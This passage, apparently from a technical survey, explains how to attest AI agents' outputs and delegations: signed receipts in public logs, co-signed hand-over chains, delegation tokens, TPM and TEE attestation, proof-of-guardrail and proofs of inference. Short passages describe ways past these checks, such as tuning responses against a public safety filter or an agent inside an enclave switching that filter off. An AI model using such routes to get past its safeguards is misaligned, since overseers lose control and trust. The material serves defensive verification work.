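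The protocol also assumes that the service is honest. If the currency company colludes with the hosting firm, it can sign a receipt for any call and any rate, and every check will pass. Figuera proposes looking for receipts from other services, because a real action that involved several services should have a receipt from each. This works for a payment, which involves the currency service, company B and the supplier's bank, but not for a single exchange-rate query, which involves no other service. Figuera presents the idea as an extra defence and gives no formal guarantee.

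A dishonest service might also repeat an old receipt to inflate the number of calls A appears to have made, perhaps to justify a larger bill. Encrypting the same receipt again produces different bytes, so A can't spot the copy by comparing envelopes. Under Sello, A counts receipts as one event if they share the same signing key, token digest, action type, input and output digests, and time to the nearest second. This rule catches accidental repeats, such as a program that submits twice after an error, but it won't stop a dishonest service, which writes the time itself and can move it forward by a second. The rule could also merge two genuine, identical calls from the same second, so when calls move money, A should treat a match as a reason to look closer.

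### What outsiders can learn from the log

Only A can read the encrypted part of a receipt, but anyone can read the header. So a competitor can see when and how often customers use the currency service, though not who they are.

Anyone who has the token, including a service that receives it, can hash it, search the log and find every service that A's agent has called with it. Figuera suggests private information retrieval, a technique for querying a database without revealing the query. This would hide A's searches from the log's operator, but it wouldn't stop a service that has the token from running its own. A simpler precaution is to give the agent a separate token for each service, though A would then have to run more searches.

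Anyone without the token has to guess it. Sello requires tokens with at least 128 bits of randomness, which makes them infeasible to guess, so it can use plain hashing. Valsorda had a similar problem with email addresses and rejected plain hashing because addresses are too easy to guess.

Log entries are permanent. If A loses its private key, it can never read its past receipts again. If someone breaks the encryption in ten years, they can read the record of what A's agent did this year, if anyone kept a copy of the log. Sello encrypts with X25519 and signs with Ed25519. Both use elliptic-curve cryptography, which is now in doubt after the discoveries that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed this month. A company that plans to publish receipts for years would do better to wait for a version with post-quantum encryption. Receipts contain digests of requests and replies, which would limit the damage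 from a break, though an attacker could guess a short, predictable request from its digest.

### Why the log's time decides revocation

Suppose a thief copies the currency service's signing key on 3 March. The service finds out on 10 March and revokes the key from noon that day. On 12 March the thief signs a receipt for a call that never took place and dates it 1 February. If A relied on the date inside the receipt, it would accept the forgery, because the key was still valid in February.

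Sello ignores that date. A rejects a receipt if its key has been revoked and the receipt entered the log at or after the revocation time. The forgery entered the log on 12 March, so A rejects it. Genuine receipts from February remain valid because they entered the log in February, and the thief can't add anything to that part of the log.

Under this rule, A will still accept receipts that the thief logged between 3 and 10 March. The service could move the revocation time back to 3 March, but A would then have to reject a week of genuine receipts too. Submitting receipts in the background causes a smaller problem, because a genuine receipt that the service signed at 11:59 on 10 March may not reach the log until after noon. SCITT does not solve these problems, because Birkholz and colleagues do not cover revocation in their document.

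Sello's rule depends on the time the log assigns to an entry, but in the first version of Rekor this time isn't part of the Merkle tree. Sigstore's *Timestamps* warns that Rekor's operator could change it without detection. Witnesses wouldn't notice the change because they check only the tree. The second version of Rekor no longer supplies times or accepts COSE entries, so Sello would need changes to work with it. Users of the second version get signed times from a separate timestamping authority, and the tool in NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* won't sign without one.

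Witnesses could provide better evidence of when a receipt was logged. A needs to show only that the receipt was in the log before the revocation. If two witnesses signed a checkpoint on 9 March and the receipt is in that checkpoint's tree, the receipt existed by 9 March. To backdate a receipt, the thief would need help from the witnesses as well as the log operator.

Sigstore has long done something very close to judging revocation by the log's time, an idea Figuera believes is new. It issues certificates that expire quickly and can use the time of entry in its log to decide whether a certificate was still valid when somebody signed.

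### Why a service would sign

Figuera acknowledges that no service had adopted Sello by May 2026 because services have nothing to gain from it. The currency company, for example, would pay for the processing and storage, reveal how busy it is, and give its customers signed evidence of its mistakes. The programming effort isn't the obstacle, since Sello's Python package, whose current release dates from June, lets a service issue receipts with a few lines of code and submits them in the background.

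Figuera suggests three things that might change this. A regulator could require receipts. The EU's AI Act already requires logging for high-risk AI systems, but that duty falls on the companies that supply and use those systems, not on a currency service that such a system calls. Customers might pay more for services that sign, although they would first have to know what a receipt is worth. The most plausible of the three is a payment network for agents that pays a service only after the service has issued a receipt. The network already handles the money, so it can enforce the rule without a law.

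Signing receipts can protect honest services from blame, a benefit that isn't discussed at length in the paper. If the hosting firm changed the rate on its way to the model, A would first suspect the currency company, and a receipt already in a public log would clear that company. A company with a good record and large customers might accept an extra half a millisecond per call for that protection. A also doesn't need every service to take part. It could start by requiring receipts in its contracts with the currency service and company B, the two that matter most for its payments.

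## Attesting work that passes through several agents

Suppose company B's agent takes the payment file from A's agent and writes a transfer order to a bank, and the money goes to the wrong account. An investigator obtains the bank's copy of the order, whose digest is h5. According to Liu and Yu, the investigator must then find out which company released these bytes and whether A approved handing the task to B. The companies may well disagree about that approval, because B wants to show that it was acting for A, and A may reply that it never gave B the job.

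B's signed output record is enough to answer the first question. If it contains h5 and B's key was safe, B's runtime released the order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents work together, recommends that every participant sign such records for its own agents' actions.

Collecting such records isn't enough to answer the second question, even if every signature is valid. B's record may name A's 09:14 record as the source of the task, but B wrote that line, and A's signature covers only A's own record. The messages between the agents may not help either. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a widely used protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, found that it doesn't reveal who started a piece of work or which agents it passed through.

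Longer chains are easier to falsify. Suppose B passes foreign transfers on to another payments firm, C. If each company signs only its own output, somebody can remove B's record and present the other two as though A had dealt with C directly, and both remaining signatures will still verify.

### Three ways to link the records

Liu and Yu compare three ways to link each record to the previous one. They call the company that hands over a task the "parent" and the company that receives it the "child".

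The simplest is a signed linked list. B hashes A's record and puts the result in its own:

prev_hash = SHA-256(canonical form of A's record)

B then signs its whole record, including this hash. As in any hash chain, editing A's record or removing B's from the middle breaks a link. Each record also includes its signed position in the chain. C's record would be third, so an investigator who receives only two records knows that one is missing.

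The second design replaces that single hash with the root of a Merkle tree, the structure that public logs use, built over all the records so far:

merkle_root = MerkleRoot(v0, v1, ..., vk)

Here v0 to vk are the records from the start of the chain. Liu and Yu include the tree because people often suggest it, but their investigator checks the whole chain, so the tree's short proofs bring little benefit.

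In the third design, both companies sign each hand-over. Liu and Yu call it a co-signed DAG, short for directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links that never loop back. The two companies sign the same text, τ:

```
τ    = Canon(domain tag, SHA-256(Canon(A's record)), B's record*)
σ_AB = ( Sign(A's private key, τ), Sign(B's private key, τ) )

* with its list of hand-over signatures left empty
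```

Canon puts the data into a canonical form. The domain tag stops anyone from reusing the signatures in another protocol. The signed data includes all of B's record, with h5, the nonce and the expiry time, except the two signatures that don't exist yet. Once both companies have signed, B's runtime signs the completed record. A hand-over between two agents at the same company needs only that company's signature.

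All three designs tie B's transfer order to a particular record from A, which contains the digest of A's payment file. An investigator who has both files can compare the account numbers. If the wrong number is already in A's file, the error started before B received the task. If the wrong number appears only in the transfer order, the error started at B.

### When a thief has the child's key

The designs differ when someone steals B's signing key. Suppose the thief also has a copy of A's 09:14 record, which isn't secret. The thief writes an order with digest h6 to pay a different account, and makes a record for it that names A's record as the parent.

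With the linked list, the thief hashes A's record, copies the hash into the new record and signs with B's key. With the Merkle variant, the thief computes a new root instead. Because neither format requires A's approval, every check passes in both cases, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that A had handed B the task behind the theft.

With co-signing, the thief also needs A's signature on τ. A's signature for the genuine order doesn't match, because τ now contains h6 instead of h5, so the verifier rejects the record.

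| Stolen key | What the thief tries | Linked list or Merkle | Co-signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's | Name A as the parent of a false order | Accepted | Rejected |
| A's | Change A's record after B's record refers to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| B's | Rewrite the later records of a task that stayed inside B | Accepted | Accepted |
| A's and B's | Invent a hand-over from A to B | Accepted | Accepted |

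In Liu and Yu's main theorem, the attacker has one child company's private key and may collect honest companies' signatures on genuine hand-overs. The attacker wins if a verifier accepts a hand-over that its honest parent never signed. Co-signing reduces the attacker's chance of winning from 1 under the other two designs to a negligible level, as long as nobody can forge the signatures or find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

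The proof is short. A verifier accepts a co-signed hand-over only if it includes the parent's signature on τ, so an attacker who wins without the parent's help must have forged that signature or broken the hash. In the other two designs, the attacker can simply write the record. The theorem mostly restates the verification rule, but it also specifies what the rule achieves.

If A's signing service approves every request that arrives with B's valid signature, the thief can get it to sign the false hand-over. By the theorem's definition, this isn't a win for the thief, because A did sign. A's service therefore has to compare each request with a list of the tasks that A's agents actually handed out. The service can't assess the order itself from τ, which contains only a digest, so B would have to send the order as well. Liu and Yu leave such rules to whoever deploys the system.

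Co-signing also doesn't protect the record of handoffs within a single company. If B's first agent passes the job to a second one, only B signs that link, so B, or a thief with its key, could later rewrite the record of which agent handled the order and when. The digest would still have to match the bank's copy. A could limit the rewriting by requiring B to promptly submit its records to an outside log.

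### What the experiments tested

In the largest test, Liu and Yu altered chains of records in predefined ways and ran them through the verifier. They inserted records without a proper parent, cut records out of the middle, moved records between chains, and changed a record after others depended on it. A fifth alteration gave one parent more children than allowed. A verifier can detect this only if there is a signed limit and the verifier counts the children.

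They tried each alteration 1,000 times on each design, then repeated the first four with the full set of output checks switched on. The verifier rejected all 27,000 altered chains from both rounds.

For a single alteration and design, no acceptances in 1,000 trials would normally suggest a true acceptance rate below about 0.4%. But an attacker isn't limited to the alterations tested, and Liu and Yu don't offer the figure as a security bound. If the signatures and hashes are sound, accepting an altered chain would have meant that a check was missing or written wrongly. So the test shows that the software applies its checks correctly in these cases. It can't show that co-signing is better, since all three designs scored the same with no keys stolen. Liu and Yu excluded an older set of attacks devised by language models because they no longer had the prompts and had since changed the format.

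A second experiment used live agents, with three programs on one laptop representing a parent company, a child company and a tool server. For each task, the parent found the child's agent through A2A, the child called the tool, and a small Llama model on the same laptop wrote the answer. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks in each of three conditions, rotating the order. They also submitted a false claim of parentage signed with only the child's key.

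| Evidence | Mean time per task | 95th percentile | Size of evidence | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770.8 ms | 846.0 ms | None | Nothing to check |
| Linked list | 826.2 ms | 941.1 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed | 813.1 ms | 927.7 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

Every genuine record passed verification. Co-signed tasks took an average of 42 milliseconds, or 5.5%, longer than tasks without evidence. But tasks using the linked list, which needs fewer signatures, took 13 milliseconds longer than co-signed ones. This is probably due to ordinary variation in the rest of the task, most of which is the roughly 680 milliseconds the model spends writing. With 30 tasks per condition, the 42-millisecond figure is also rough. Liu and Yu's separate timings of the co-signing steps are a better guide, at 11.6 milliseconds to issue the evidence and 16.7 to verify it.

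For the third experiment, the researchers put the parent's signer, the child's signer and a coordinator on three Amazon cloud hosts in separate data-centre zones. All 1,000 co-signed paths verified, and each took an average of 3.7 milliseconds to issue and 5.0 to check. The system also rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked child key. The test used no models or encrypted connections, and the researchers controlled every host. A deployment between two real companies would also involve a slower network and each company's own security reviews.

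### The parent has to be available

The larger drawback of co-signing is that B can't complete a hand-over without A. If A's signing service rejects the request or doesn't respond in time, the hand-over fails and the work stops.

The timing is also awkward. Since τ includes h5, A can sign only after B's agent has written the transfer order, and B has to hold the order back until the signature arrives. If A's service goes down for two hours and B's records expire after one, B has to make new records and ask again. Signing this late may be welcome for a large payment, because A gets a last chance to check the order before the money moves. It suits a long report less well, because A could refuse to sign after B had done the work, leaving B with no evidence that A had ordered it.

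Liu and Yu recommend the linked list for hand-overs inside one company and co-signing between companies, with a queue for requests that have to wait. That seems right for A and B. Co-signing would probably be too slow and fragile for an agent that buys hundreds of small answers an hour from outside services, and each approval would add little.

### Delegation tokens

A can instead approve the task before B starts, by giving B's agent a signed token that travels with the work. The token must carry a signature that only A can make. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested a four-party health insurance workflow that protected its delegation evidence with a shared-secret HMAC. The system rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack, but in a separate test, an intermediary who held the shared secret could change what the original party had authorised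 and produce valid evidence for the new version.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) introduces the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which uses public-key signatures. A token starts with a block in which A sets out what the agents may do, how much they may spend and how many times they may pass the task on. Whoever delegates the task adds a signed block that names the next agent, gives a reason and may narrow the permission. The agent that does the work can add a completion block with a digest of the result.

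A's signature on the block that names B is good evidence that A approved the hand-over, because a thief with only B's key couldn't make that block. In their comparison of schemes, Liu and Yu mark AIP as having no parent co-signature, which is true of individual outputs but leaves out this protection. A thief could still misuse a token that A had already given to B, possibly without B's key. The current specification, Prakash's *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026), describes the token as a bearer credential, meaning that anyone who copies it can use it within its limits until it expires. Prakash recommends another mechanism, such as signed web messages, to prove that the presenter is the intended agent.

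Verifiers need to check the limits as well as the signatures. Suppose A allows B to spend 20,000 dollars, and B's agent passes the task to C with a limit of 50,000. Every block can still have a valid signature. The original paper relied on the token format to reject such a chain, but the specification says that the format doesn't ensure this and requires verifiers to compare the limits at every step. The one attack that got past Donno and colleagues' system exposed the same kind of gap. Even when the limit is correct, the token doesn't record what has been spent, so B could use a 20,000-dollar token for two payments of 12,000 dollars.

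Prakash made 600 attempts to defeat AIP, 100 in each of six categories, and all of them failed. An ordinary signed token also stopped the attacks in four of the categories. It didn't stop the other two, delegating too many times and leaving out the reason for a delegation, because it has no rules about either. The comparison therefore mostly confirms that AIP has features an ordinary token lacks. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP added 2.4 milliseconds to tasks that took about 2.7 seconds.

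AIP's evidence about the final output is weaker because the completion block is optional and the working agent signs it. A hijacked agent could leave the block out, or sign the digest of a harmless order and send a different one to the bank. The bank's copy would match no digest, which is suspicious but doesn't prove who sent it. Prakash calls the claims in the completion block self-reported, and AIP lets the delegator or an outside party check the result and add a signature.

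The Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP) has no digest of the output at all. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, designed it to record which person authorised a task and how it moved between agents. The token contains the person's request in plain language, and each hand-over adds an entry, called a hop, with the agent's name, the time and a short summary of what the agent is doing. The signature on each hop covers everything before it:

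hop_signature = Sign(issuer's private key, [root signature, hop 1, ..., new hop])

In the current version, the issuer, here A, signs every hop with the same key. The revised specification, Dalugoda's *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (2026), acknowledges that a hop naming B shows only that A recorded the hand-over. B's agent signed nothing and may not have known about the hand-over. This is the reverse of the linked list, where the investigator has only B's word that A was involved. Because A signs every hop, it has to be reachable whenever an agent extends the chain, as in co-signing, although anyone can verify the finished token offline.

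Like other chained records, an HDP token still verifies after someone cuts hops off the end. If B passed the task to C and later wanted to hide this, B could present the token as it stood before C's hop. The same trick fails with Liu and Yu's records if the investigator has the payment order that C released, because the order's digest won't match B's record. In HDP, by contrast, the summary "paid the supplier's invoice" fits a payment order to any account.

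HDP is more useful for finding where a request's meaning changed. A's accountant might ask for "this month's approved invoices", A's agent might pass this on as "all open invoices", and B's agent might then pay one that A was disputing. Each step looks reasonable alone, but an auditor can find the change by comparing the summaries with the original request. Dalugoda's first paper had agents verify the token before acting. The October revision forbids this and keeps HDP for audits, on the grounds that a second access check gives attackers another way in.

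| | Co-signed records | AIP | HDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did A approve the hand-over to B? | Yes, A signs once B's output exists | Yes, A signs in advance and sets limits | A signs an entry that names B |
| Did B accept the task? | Yes, B signs the hand-over | Only if B signs a later block | Not shown |
| Which bytes did B release? | B's runtime signs their digest | B's agent may sign a digest of the result | Not shown |

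Prakash also compares AIP with nine requirements for delegation between unrelated companies from Reece's *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (2026). AIP doesn't meet two of them. It doesn't prove that whoever presents the token is the intended agent, and it doesn't provide evidence of what the person behind the request was entitled to do. For example, if A's accountant may approve only up to 5,000 euros, B can't learn that from the token.

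A and B could reasonably use an AIP token to decide whether B should start, and a record signed by B's runtime to show which order B sent. That would answer both of the investigator's questions without making B wait for A mid-job. But A's approval would cover the task, not the particular order, so a thief with B's key and an unexpired token could still forge an order that appeared to have A's approval.

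## Attesting the program and the machine behind an output

Signed records and delegation tokens can establish who ordered a transfer and who released it, but not which software did the work. Suppose the hosting firm has promised company A that the payment agent uses a model that A's auditors tested, and that its runtime checks every account number against A's supplier list. The firm then switches to a smaller model to save money, and an engineer later turns off the account check. The runtime still signs records with all the right fields, and every signature verifies.

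Naming the model in the record doesn't prove which model produced the output. As Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, the software under suspicion writes every field, including the one that identifies the software. Better evidence has to come from a component beneath that software, one the operator can't rewrite.

### Measured boot and TPM quotes

Most servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own keys and a set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). A register used for measuring the boot starts at a fixed value, normally zero. Software can't write to it directly and can only extend it:

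new value = H(old value, digest)

In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one and extends a register with the digest before starting it. The firmware measures the boot loader, the boot loader measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure the agent's runtime and the file of model weights. If the digests are m1, m2 and m3, the register finally holds H(H(H(0, m1), m2), m3), a hash chain like the ones that link records. A doctored boot loader could record a false digest for the operating system it loads, but it can't remove its own digest, which is already in the register. Nothing measures the first piece of firmware, so everyone has to trust it.

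To report the result, the TPM signs a quote with a key that it never releases:

quote = Sign(attestation key, register values, qualifying data)

Whoever requests the quote supplies the qualifying data. The verifier compares the register values with reference values for a machine running the right software.

Quotes are awkward to use because they cover the whole machine. A routine firmware update changes the registers, so the verifier needs new reference values after each one. A quote also describes only what the machine loaded, so an attacker who breaks into a program after it starts may leave the registers unchanged. A quote covers the model only if something measures the weights, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do this.

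### Attestation documents from a TEE

A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces the amount of software that B has to trust. The processor isolates one program or virtual machine and prevents the rest of the machine, including the operator's system software, from accessing its memory. When a program loads, the TEE records its digest, the measurement m. The program can then request an attestation document, which contains m and a field for data the program supplies. The document is signed with a key whose certificate leads back to the chip maker, such as Intel or AMD, or to Amazon Web Services (AWS) for its Nitro Enclaves.

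B also needs to know what m should be. If the runtime's source code is public and always builds to the same bytes, B or an auditor can build it and calculate m. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services that run models in TEEs and keep public logs of their attestation documents and code changes, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE for virtual machines, stresses that attestation shows which code loaded, not whether that code is correct. If the approved runtime has a bug in its account check, every document it produces will still have the expected measurement m.

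### The roles in RATS

The IETF's architecture for Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS), RFC 9334, gives names to the parties and messages. Sokolov's summary of it fits the payment example like this:

| RATS term | In the payment example |
|---|---|
| Attester | The hosting firm's server, which reports on its own state |
| Evidence | The TPM quote or TEE attestation document |
| Endorsement | The chip maker's statement about the chip and its keys |
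| Reference values | The measurements of the runtime and model that A approved |
| Verifier | Whoever compares the evidence with the reference values |
| Attestation result | The verifier's verdict |
| Relying party | Company B |

In RATS, the attester is the machine being examined, not the component that signs a statement about an output. "Attesting platform" is a better name for that machine.

RATS separates the verifier from the relying party. B, a payments firm, probably doesn't want to track firmware versions for other companies' servers, so it could leave that to a specialist running an open-source verifier such as Veraison. B would then have to trust the specialist too. A standard format for evidence has existed since 2025, but the formats for results were still drafts when Sokolov wrote in July 2026.

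### Tying an output to the machine

An attestation document about a server isn't yet evidence about the payment file. The hosting firm could run the approved runtime on one server, obtain a genuine document from it, and send that document to B with a file from another server. To prevent this, the runtime puts a digest of its work in the document's data field:

```
d        = Hash(x, r, n)
document = Sign(platform key, m, d)
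```

Here x is the input, r is the output and n is a fresh nonce that B chose. B recomputes d from its own copies. If anyone has changed the file, d won't match, and an old document won't match the new nonce. A program that already keeps signed records can use a record's digest in place of x and r.

The hardware signs whatever value the program supplies. B can believe d only because m identifies a program whose published code always sets that field to the hash of the real input and output. If the approved runtime would also attest any digest it was given, the firm could get a valid document for a file the runtime had never processed. On a machine with a TPM, other programs may be able to request quotes too, so the verifier has to consider everything that was allowed to run there.

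Requesting a document for every output takes time. Instead, the runtime can generate a key pair inside the TEE, put the hash of the public key in one document, and sign its outputs with the private key. B checks the document once, then only the ordinary signature on each output. Signing the output records in Liu and Yu's scheme this way would keep the signing key away from the hosting firm, which an ordinary runtime can't do. The document gets older, though, so B should ask for a new one from time to time.

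Services that run models in TEEs often tie the attestation document to an encrypted connection, so that customers know where their prompts are going. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden in which a client checked a genuine server but ended up encrypting its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the document to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. If the document also covers the output, a machine that has hijacked the connection can still read the prompt, but it can't get the genuine runtime to attest a reply that the hijacking machine produced.

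### Proving that a filter ran

For example, Jin and colleagues built a proof-of-guardrail system to guard against a developer who advertises a safety filter, or guardrail, and then skips it. The filter and the program that enforces it are public, but the developer wants to keep the agent private. The program therefore loads first, and the TEE measures it. The program then takes in the agent as secret data, passes every input and output through the filter, and obtains a document containing m and Hash(x, r).

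The researchers ran agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, in an AWS Nitro Enclave, with GPT-5.1 as the model. As filters, they tried Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which looks up an answer's factual claims on the web. They also put an agent on the messaging service Telegram, where other users could ask it for its attestation document in the chat.

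They then simulated three kinds of tampering. Verification failed in all 10 trials with a changed line of filter code, all 100 with a changed byte in the document, and all 100 with a changed response. Like Liu and Yu's tests with altered records, these trials confirm that the software makes the comparisons it should, but they don't show what an attacker who can break the enclave could do.

| Step | In the enclave | Ordinary server | Increase |
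|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Response, safety test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Response, factual test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Producing a document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The paper gives an average slowdown of 34%, which matches the average of the two safety test rows, but all four rows average 30%. These figures are rough because every model call went to an outside service, and response times in the enclave varied widely.

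The enclave's server cost 19.2 cents an hour, or about $140 a month. That is 18.5 times the price of the server that the researchers consider sufficient for OpenClaw without a TEE, which costs 1.04 cents an hour, or about $8 a month. Most of the difference comes from the size of the machine, because the enclave has to hold a whole operating system in memory. A company that already runs its agent on a larger server would see a much smaller increase.

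The calls to outside models also limit what the document proves. The program in the enclave sent the text to another company's service to be checked by Llama Guard, then acted on the answer. The document is good evidence that the program made the request and followed the verdict, but B has to trust that the service used Llama Guard. The same applies to GPT-5.1. To attest the model itself, the operator would have to run it inside a TEE, which for a large model requires graphics processors with TEE support.

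Llama Guard detected 54% of unsafe responses in the test, so if an agent produces 100 similar ones, about 46 will pass, each with a valid proof that the filter ran. If the agent rewrites each blocked response once, and the rewrite has the same chance of passing, about 71 of the 100 will get through. Real attempts aren't independent, but a dishonest developer may get even more through, because the filter is public and the developer can test responses against it beforehand.

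An agent that can run commands in the enclave might also attack the enforcing program, for example by switching off the filter. The TEE doesn't measure the agent, which arrives after the public program has loaded. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer supply only prompts, not executable code.

The design would work better for company A with a simpler check, such as whether an account number is on a supplier list. That check has a definite answer, so proof that it ran and succeeded would be much more useful to B than proof that a classifier had found nothing wrong. B would also need the digest of the list in the document, since the hosting firm could otherwise supply a list that includes the thief's account.

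### Combining hardware evidence with a record of the action

Sokolov pairs a signed record of an action, including who authorised it and its outcome, with a TPM quote. The quote's qualifying data combines a digest of the outcome with a fresh nonce from the verifier. One register, PCR 3, represents the model. The verifier uses the record to decide whether the action was authorised and, separately, uses the quote to assess the state of the machine.

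| What Sokolov did | Result |
|---|---|
| Left everything as expected and used a fresh nonce | Attested |
| Put a different digest in the model's register | Contested |
| Answered a new nonce with an old quote | Expired |
| Attached a forged outcome to a genuine quote | Rejected, with no verdict on the machine |

The hosting firm's cheaper model is an example of the second case. The record would show an authorised payment, but the registers wouldn't match the model A approved. B should investigate a Contested result before calling it fraud, because an unannounced firmware update can also cause one. Likewise, Expired covers both a replay attack and a legitimate server whose evidence is out of date.

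The experiment ran on one developer's computer using swtpm, a program that emulates a TPM. It shows that the steps work together, but it gives no hardware protection, since whoever controls that computer controls the emulated TPM. Sokolov also used a placeholder digest in PCR 3 instead of hashing an actual model, and the record was synthetic. A real test would have to measure the weights, which may occupy hundreds of gigabytes across several machines, and show that the runtime used those weights for a given output.

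### Why B can't just run the model again

Even if B had the model and the prompt, two things would make it hard to check the output by repeating the run and comparing digests. The first is sampling. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the runtime usually picks one at random. If "Monday" has a probability of 60% and "Friday" 40%, two honest runs may give different answers.

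A runtime can avoid the random choice by always taking the likeliest token, known as greedy decoding. Even then the results may differ, because computers round off decimal arithmetic and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

A graphics processor splits up long sums and adds the parts in an order that can depend on its software and on how many requests it is handling at once. Different orders give slightly different totals, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that one changed choice affects every token after it. B's digest would then not match, even though nobody had cheated.

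An operator can make a run repeatable by recording everything Sokolov lists, including the sampling settings and the exact state of the random number generator, and by using software that fixes the order of the arithmetic. To repeat the run, B would still need the weights, which the makers of closed models don't release.

### Proofs that a particular model ran

With a cryptographic proof of inference, B needs neither the weights nor a trusted chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights. For each reply, it then produces a proof that the committed model gives that reply to the prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

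These proofs used to be far too slow for most purposes. *DiFR* (2025) cites a time of 803 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, and an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but once the reply exists, a prover can check all its tokens in a single pass, as Solberg's system does.

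Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), it handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor for a Llama 4 model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Per processor, proving takes about 72 times as much work as serving the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

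Solberg's Sable proves 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on a single workstation processor, for about 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model in Solberg's own serving software. The multiple would be higher against normal serving, because Solberg's software takes 2.7 times as long to read prompts as a standard 8-bit version.

Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model's weights. But a Sable proof covers every token of the reply, where the reply stopped and any random sampling. Solberg writes that a FlashProve proof by default checks one token, the greedy choice that follows a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser rule. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and a reply the provider has cut short still passes verification, as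 a shorter reply.

Both systems replace the model's decimal arithmetic with whole numbers, because a proof needs exact steps. This changes the model slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's model disagrees with the original at 6.8% or 9.4%, depending on the text. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's conversion lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics by at most 1.7 percentage points. The provider has to serve the whole-number version to everyone who wants a proof, because it may be unable to prove an honest reply from the original.

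Suppose A's agent makes ten model calls of 4,096 tokens to prepare the 10,800-euro payment. With Sable, the proofs would cost 64 cents, take up 1.4 gigabytes and keep one of B's processor cores busy for about three minutes. That is affordable for a payment of this size, but not for an agent answering routine emails. The proofs don't show whether the information in the prompts is accurate, however. If the hosting firm gave the model a false exchange rate, they would all still verify, so B would also need evidence from the runtime or the currency service about what went into the prompts.

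The proof software needs checking too. FlashProve's team proved the protocol's properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. A verifier error could let B accept a false proof. A prover error can't, but it might leak the provider's weights.

### Checking a sample

A provider can save most of this work by committing to its whole computation and then proving only parts of it, chosen at random after the commitment. If a fraction s of the parts is wrong and the verifier samples k of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

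1 − (1 − s)^k

With 100 samples, a provider that faked 10% of the work would fail the check 99.997% of the time, and one that faked 1% would fail 63% of the time. The method is best at catching providers that fake much or all of the work, such as by using a smaller model for the entire reply.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested a scheme of this type on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Committing to the computation took 5.8 milliseconds and checking it took 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the whole computation. The proof contains some of the model's weights, which may rule the scheme out for closed models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested sampled proofs on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but its evidence at that size comes from a single run.

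In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to do this for closed models without changing how the provider serves them. The system allows each sampled step a small rounding error, so the provider can keep its normal arithmetic. The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. With the default settings, a provider can fake just under half of the computation in every reply, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. The only full proof time Song reports is 450 seconds, for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters.

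### Statistical checks

If the verifier has the weights, the evidence can take much less computation. With *TOPLOC*, the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values as it generates text. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks whether the values match closely enough, allowing for rounding. This is faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens together. In the tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. *DiFR* similarly compares the provider's tokens with those that a trusted copy would choose using the same random seed.

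| | FlashProve | Sable | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | About 33 kB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core | Less than generating the text |
| Verifier needs the weights | No | No | Yes |
| Hides the weights from the verifier | Yes | No, after many proofs | Not applicable |

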